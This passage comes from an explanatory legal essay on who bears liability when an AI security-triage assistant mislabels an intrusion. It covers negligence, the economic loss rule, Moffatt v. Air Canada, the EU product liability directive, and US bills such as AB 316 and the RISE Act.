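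A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that a later wrongful act, called a superseding cause, was the real reason for the harm. The attacker's crime might be such an act. The Calvary judge left this question open because the answer depends partly on whether the crime was foreseeable. The defence looks weak for a security provider, whose customers pay it to anticipate crimes. It doesn't arise in Case B, where the analyst's own action stopped the server. If the freight company was slow to help reconnect the server, the provider could argue instead that the stoppage should have lasted two hours rather than 14.

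### Purely financial loss

In many countries, a claimant usually can't recover purely financial loss through a negligence claim. US lawyers call this the economic loss rule. If a contractor cuts a power cable, the cable's owner can claim for the damage, but a nearby shop may be unable to claim for its lost sales. The rule prevents one mistake from creating unlimited claims, and it encourages businesses to divide financial risks by contract. German law contains a similar restriction, but French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss.

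The rule has defeated several claims after cyberattacks:

- In 2021, a federal court in Massachusetts dismissed Zoll Medical's negligence claim against an IT vendor over leaked health data. Zoll had no direct contract with the vendor, as Freeman Mathis & Gary (2021) explain.
- A care-home company sued its payroll supplier, UKG, over a 2021 ransomware outage. A California federal judge applied the rule and found that the company hadn't shown gross negligence, according to HR Dive.
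- Healthcare workers who went unpaid after an outage of the same payroll system lost their negligence claim in Massachusetts (Mealey's' *Dismissal Partially Granted In Class Row With Software Company Over Cloud Outage* (2025)).

Zoll was in much the same position as the freight company would be if it sued the vendor in Case A. But there are two ways around the rule, one of which is a special relationship between the parties. After attackers exploited Accellion's file-transfer software, a California federal judge let a negligence claim against the company proceed because the claimants had adequately alleged such a relationship between Accellion and the people whose data it carried (Bloomberg Law's *Accellion Loses Bid to Toss Negligence Claim in Data Breach Suit* (2024)). The 8,000 people in Case A could make this argument against a company that had handled their data, though less easily against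 the developer of a model that had only produced a label.

The other is to show property damage. The Calvary judge held that a company's complete loss of its data, even if temporary, was "sufficiently tangible" to count. Earlier data-breach cases differed because the owners still had their data after someone copied it. If other courts agree, the locked files in Case A may count as damaged property, but the copied personal data won't. But this is a preliminary ruling from one trial court, so it is weak support for a 4 million euro claim.

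Case B involved no property damage. The server and its data were intact, and the freight company lost only 14 hours of business. Where the economic loss rule applies, the company's claim depends almost entirely on the contract.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Negligent misrepresentation is a negligence claim that can cover purely financial loss. It applies when someone reasonably relies on a careless false statement. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied it to a chatbot's statement in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

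Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. A page linked from the answer gave the airline's policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt booked at full price, applied within the 90 days and didn't get the discount.

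The tribunal found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the answer was misleading, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It also found Moffatt's reliance on the answer reasonable, because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission". The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

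The decision supports the point that the companies in Cases A and B can't blame their AI systems as if they were separate people. It has little authority beyond that. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially. Air Canada didn't submit the contract terms it was relying on, so the tribunal never decided whether a disclaimer would have protected it.

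A disclaimer would matter in a dispute between the managed provider and the vendor. The provider's analysts are professionals, and the vendor tells them in its terms to verify the output, so the provider would find it much harder than Moffatt did to show reasonable reliance. The freight company has a different problem, since it never saw the assistant's label and so didn't rely on it directly.

Air Canada also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. A provider that fails to produce its logs could face a similar inference. It also can't assume that its AI-assisted investigation will stay private. According to Epstein Becker Green, a Massachusetts judge ruled that AI output isn't protected as legal work product unless someone produces it for a lawyer or at a lawyer's direction.

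### Europe's new product liability rules

A product liability claim doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software. It covers products first marketed after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software.

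The rules would help most when a missed attack injures someone. Suppose a hospital's AI adviser labels an intrusion harmless and an analyst closes the alert. The intruder then disables medical equipment, and a patient is hurt. The patient could claim compensation from the vendor by proving a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage failed to do so. This factor fits a security tool well, but one missed attack doesn't by itself prove a defect. The vendor could argue that nobody expects perfect detection and that it had declared a 1% miss rate. The patient could answer that the adviser missed this type of attack nearly every time, so the 1% average was misleading.

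A vendor doesn't prove that an old version was defective by releasing a better one. California's Supreme Court took a related position in August 2026, holding that a drug company has no duty to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell a safer alternative (Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026)). The analogy is limited because the newer drug hadn't completed large-scale human testing, whereas an AI vendor may already have tested a safer model and be able to release it overnight.

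The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes a defect. But the vendor only has to disclose evidence it has, so it may avoid this presumption if it lawfully deleted its logs after six months. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The vendor can rebut all of these presumptions. The patient generally has up to ten years to claim.

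Several other provisions would weaken the defences a vendor might use in a SOC case:

- The analyst's mistake and the attacker's crime don't reduce the vendor's liability to the patient.
- A contract can't limit what the patient recovers.
- The vendor remains liable for a defect that arrived in a later update under its control.
- The model developer can be liable as well, if a defect in its model made the vendor's product defective.

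The human reviewer therefore gives the vendor much less protection here than in a negligence case.

### What the directive leaves out

Neither the freight company nor its insurer can use the directive, because only natural persons have rights under it. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It therefore does not cover the company's losses of 4 million euros in Case A and 600,000 euros in Case B.

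The 8,000 people are natural persons, but most of them probably couldn't use the directive either, because it covers the destruction or corruption of private data, and the attacker copied data that a company held. Someone who developed a medically recognised psychological condition might have a claim.

Data protection law is a better route for the 8,000. The GDPR lets people claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about hacked Bulgarian tax records that fear of misuse can be enough. A breach alone doesn't prove that security was inadequate, but the organisation responsible for the data must prove that its security was appropriate. To do that, the freight company would need evidence about its provider's testing and staffing.

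It is also unclear whether AI advice counts as a product. A recital to the directive treats software as a product even if customers use it online, and includes AI providers among the developers it covers. It also states that "information is not, however, to be considered a product" (EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). A vendor could argue that a label such as "scheduled backup" is information.

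The vendor could cite a 2021 judgment about an Austrian newspaper. A column recommended covering aching joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the printed paper.

A security assistant is different because its purpose is to produce the label. A smoke alarm also provides information, and most people would call one that stays silent during a fire defective. A court would probably treat a wrong triage verdict as a software defect for the same reason. A general chatbot's answer to a question about a server is closer to the newspaper column, and the outcome of a claim over it is harder to predict.

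Some countries may also lack the national law needed for a claim. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing it into national law, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, the claim depends on how far judges can adapt existing law.

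The results may differ even between countries that meet it. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for the presumptions about complex products. Most countries let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland does not. Even where that defence is available, a security vendor would struggle to use it, given the published research on AI triage errors.

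A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people harmed by AI prove negligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement. Unlike the product rules, the directive would have covered claims by businesses. But its recitals excluded damage that followed from a human decision when the AI had only given advice, reasoning that such damage is easy to trace to the person. The directive would therefore not have covered Cases A and B. That reasoning is doubtful, since it took two experiments to work out why the analyst in Case A closed the alert.

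### State and federal law in the United States

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada came close to making this argument. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. In Case A, the provider could point to the outdated schedule. The law matters more for products that close alerts automatically, because there is no analyst to share the blame.

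Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would shield AI developers from many civil claims over errors that occur when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design, performance and limitations. The protection wouldn't cover reckless or intentional misconduct.

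The bill was written with doctors and lawyers in mind, and it is uncertain whether SOC analysts would qualify, since most need no licence. If they did, the managed provider could recover losses from fewer companies after Case A. In exchange, the provider might learn more about the model's weaknesses before relying on it.

Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so AB 316 still applies unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

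### Who should bear the loss

One influential answer, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1960s, is to place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take the precaution, and nobody spends more on safety than necessary. The table uses invented costs for preventing the mistake in Case A.

| Party | Precaution | Cost per customer per year |
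|---|---|---|
| Freight company | Tell the provider whenever the backup schedule changes | 120 euros |
| Vendor | Compare the schedule with recent backups and warn if they differ | 300 euros |
| Managed provider | Have someone investigate all 60 bulk file-access alerts | 3,000 euros |
| Model developer | Train the model not to guess "backup" without evidence | Unknown, but spread across many vendors |

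The freight company's precaution is the cheapest, but it depends on someone remembering to take it. The vendor's check costs a little more and works for every customer that forgets. The check was also feasible, because the logs had shown backups starting at 04:00 for three weeks. On these figures, the vendor should bear much of the loss, but the contracts described earlier left it with 1.5%.

The managed provider, as the user, should arguably bear the loss because it chooses when to rely on the advice. It knows which servers matter, can call the customer and decides how many analysts to hire. The RISE Act rests on a similar view of professionals. This argument is strong in Case B, where one phone call could have prevented the stoppage. It is weak when the reviewer's screen doesn't show the evidence needed to spot the error, because liability can't then make the reviewer more likely to catch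 it.

Vendors can object that they would be insuring their customers against crime, and that they would raise prices or withdraw products that prevent more attacks than they miss. They also already pay heavily for visible failures. CrowdStrike's quarterly report and its *Commitments and Contingencies* show that it had recorded about $196 million in expenses from the July 2024 outage, after insurance, by the end of April 2026. No court had found it liable to Delta by then.

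The objection is a good reason not to make vendors pay for every missed attack, but a weaker reason not to hold them liable for careless testing or a known defect. Market pressure also works poorly when errors are hidden. The 2024 outage was widely noticed, but when a product mislabels one alert, the vendor's other customers may never hear about it.

A developer can correct a general weakness in its model for all vendors at once, which is the best argument for making the developer pay. But it knows little about how vendors and their customers use the model. It seems fairest to hold the developer responsible for weaknesses it knew about and didn't disclose, and for model changes it made without warning.

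Companies that deal with each other can change any of these allocations by contract, though a small customer may have little bargaining power. The 8,000 people can't negotiate, don't know which company made which mistake, and in most cases lost too little to justify an expert replay. The law should therefore let them recover in full from the freight company when its security was inadequate, and leave that company to pursue the provider and the vendor.
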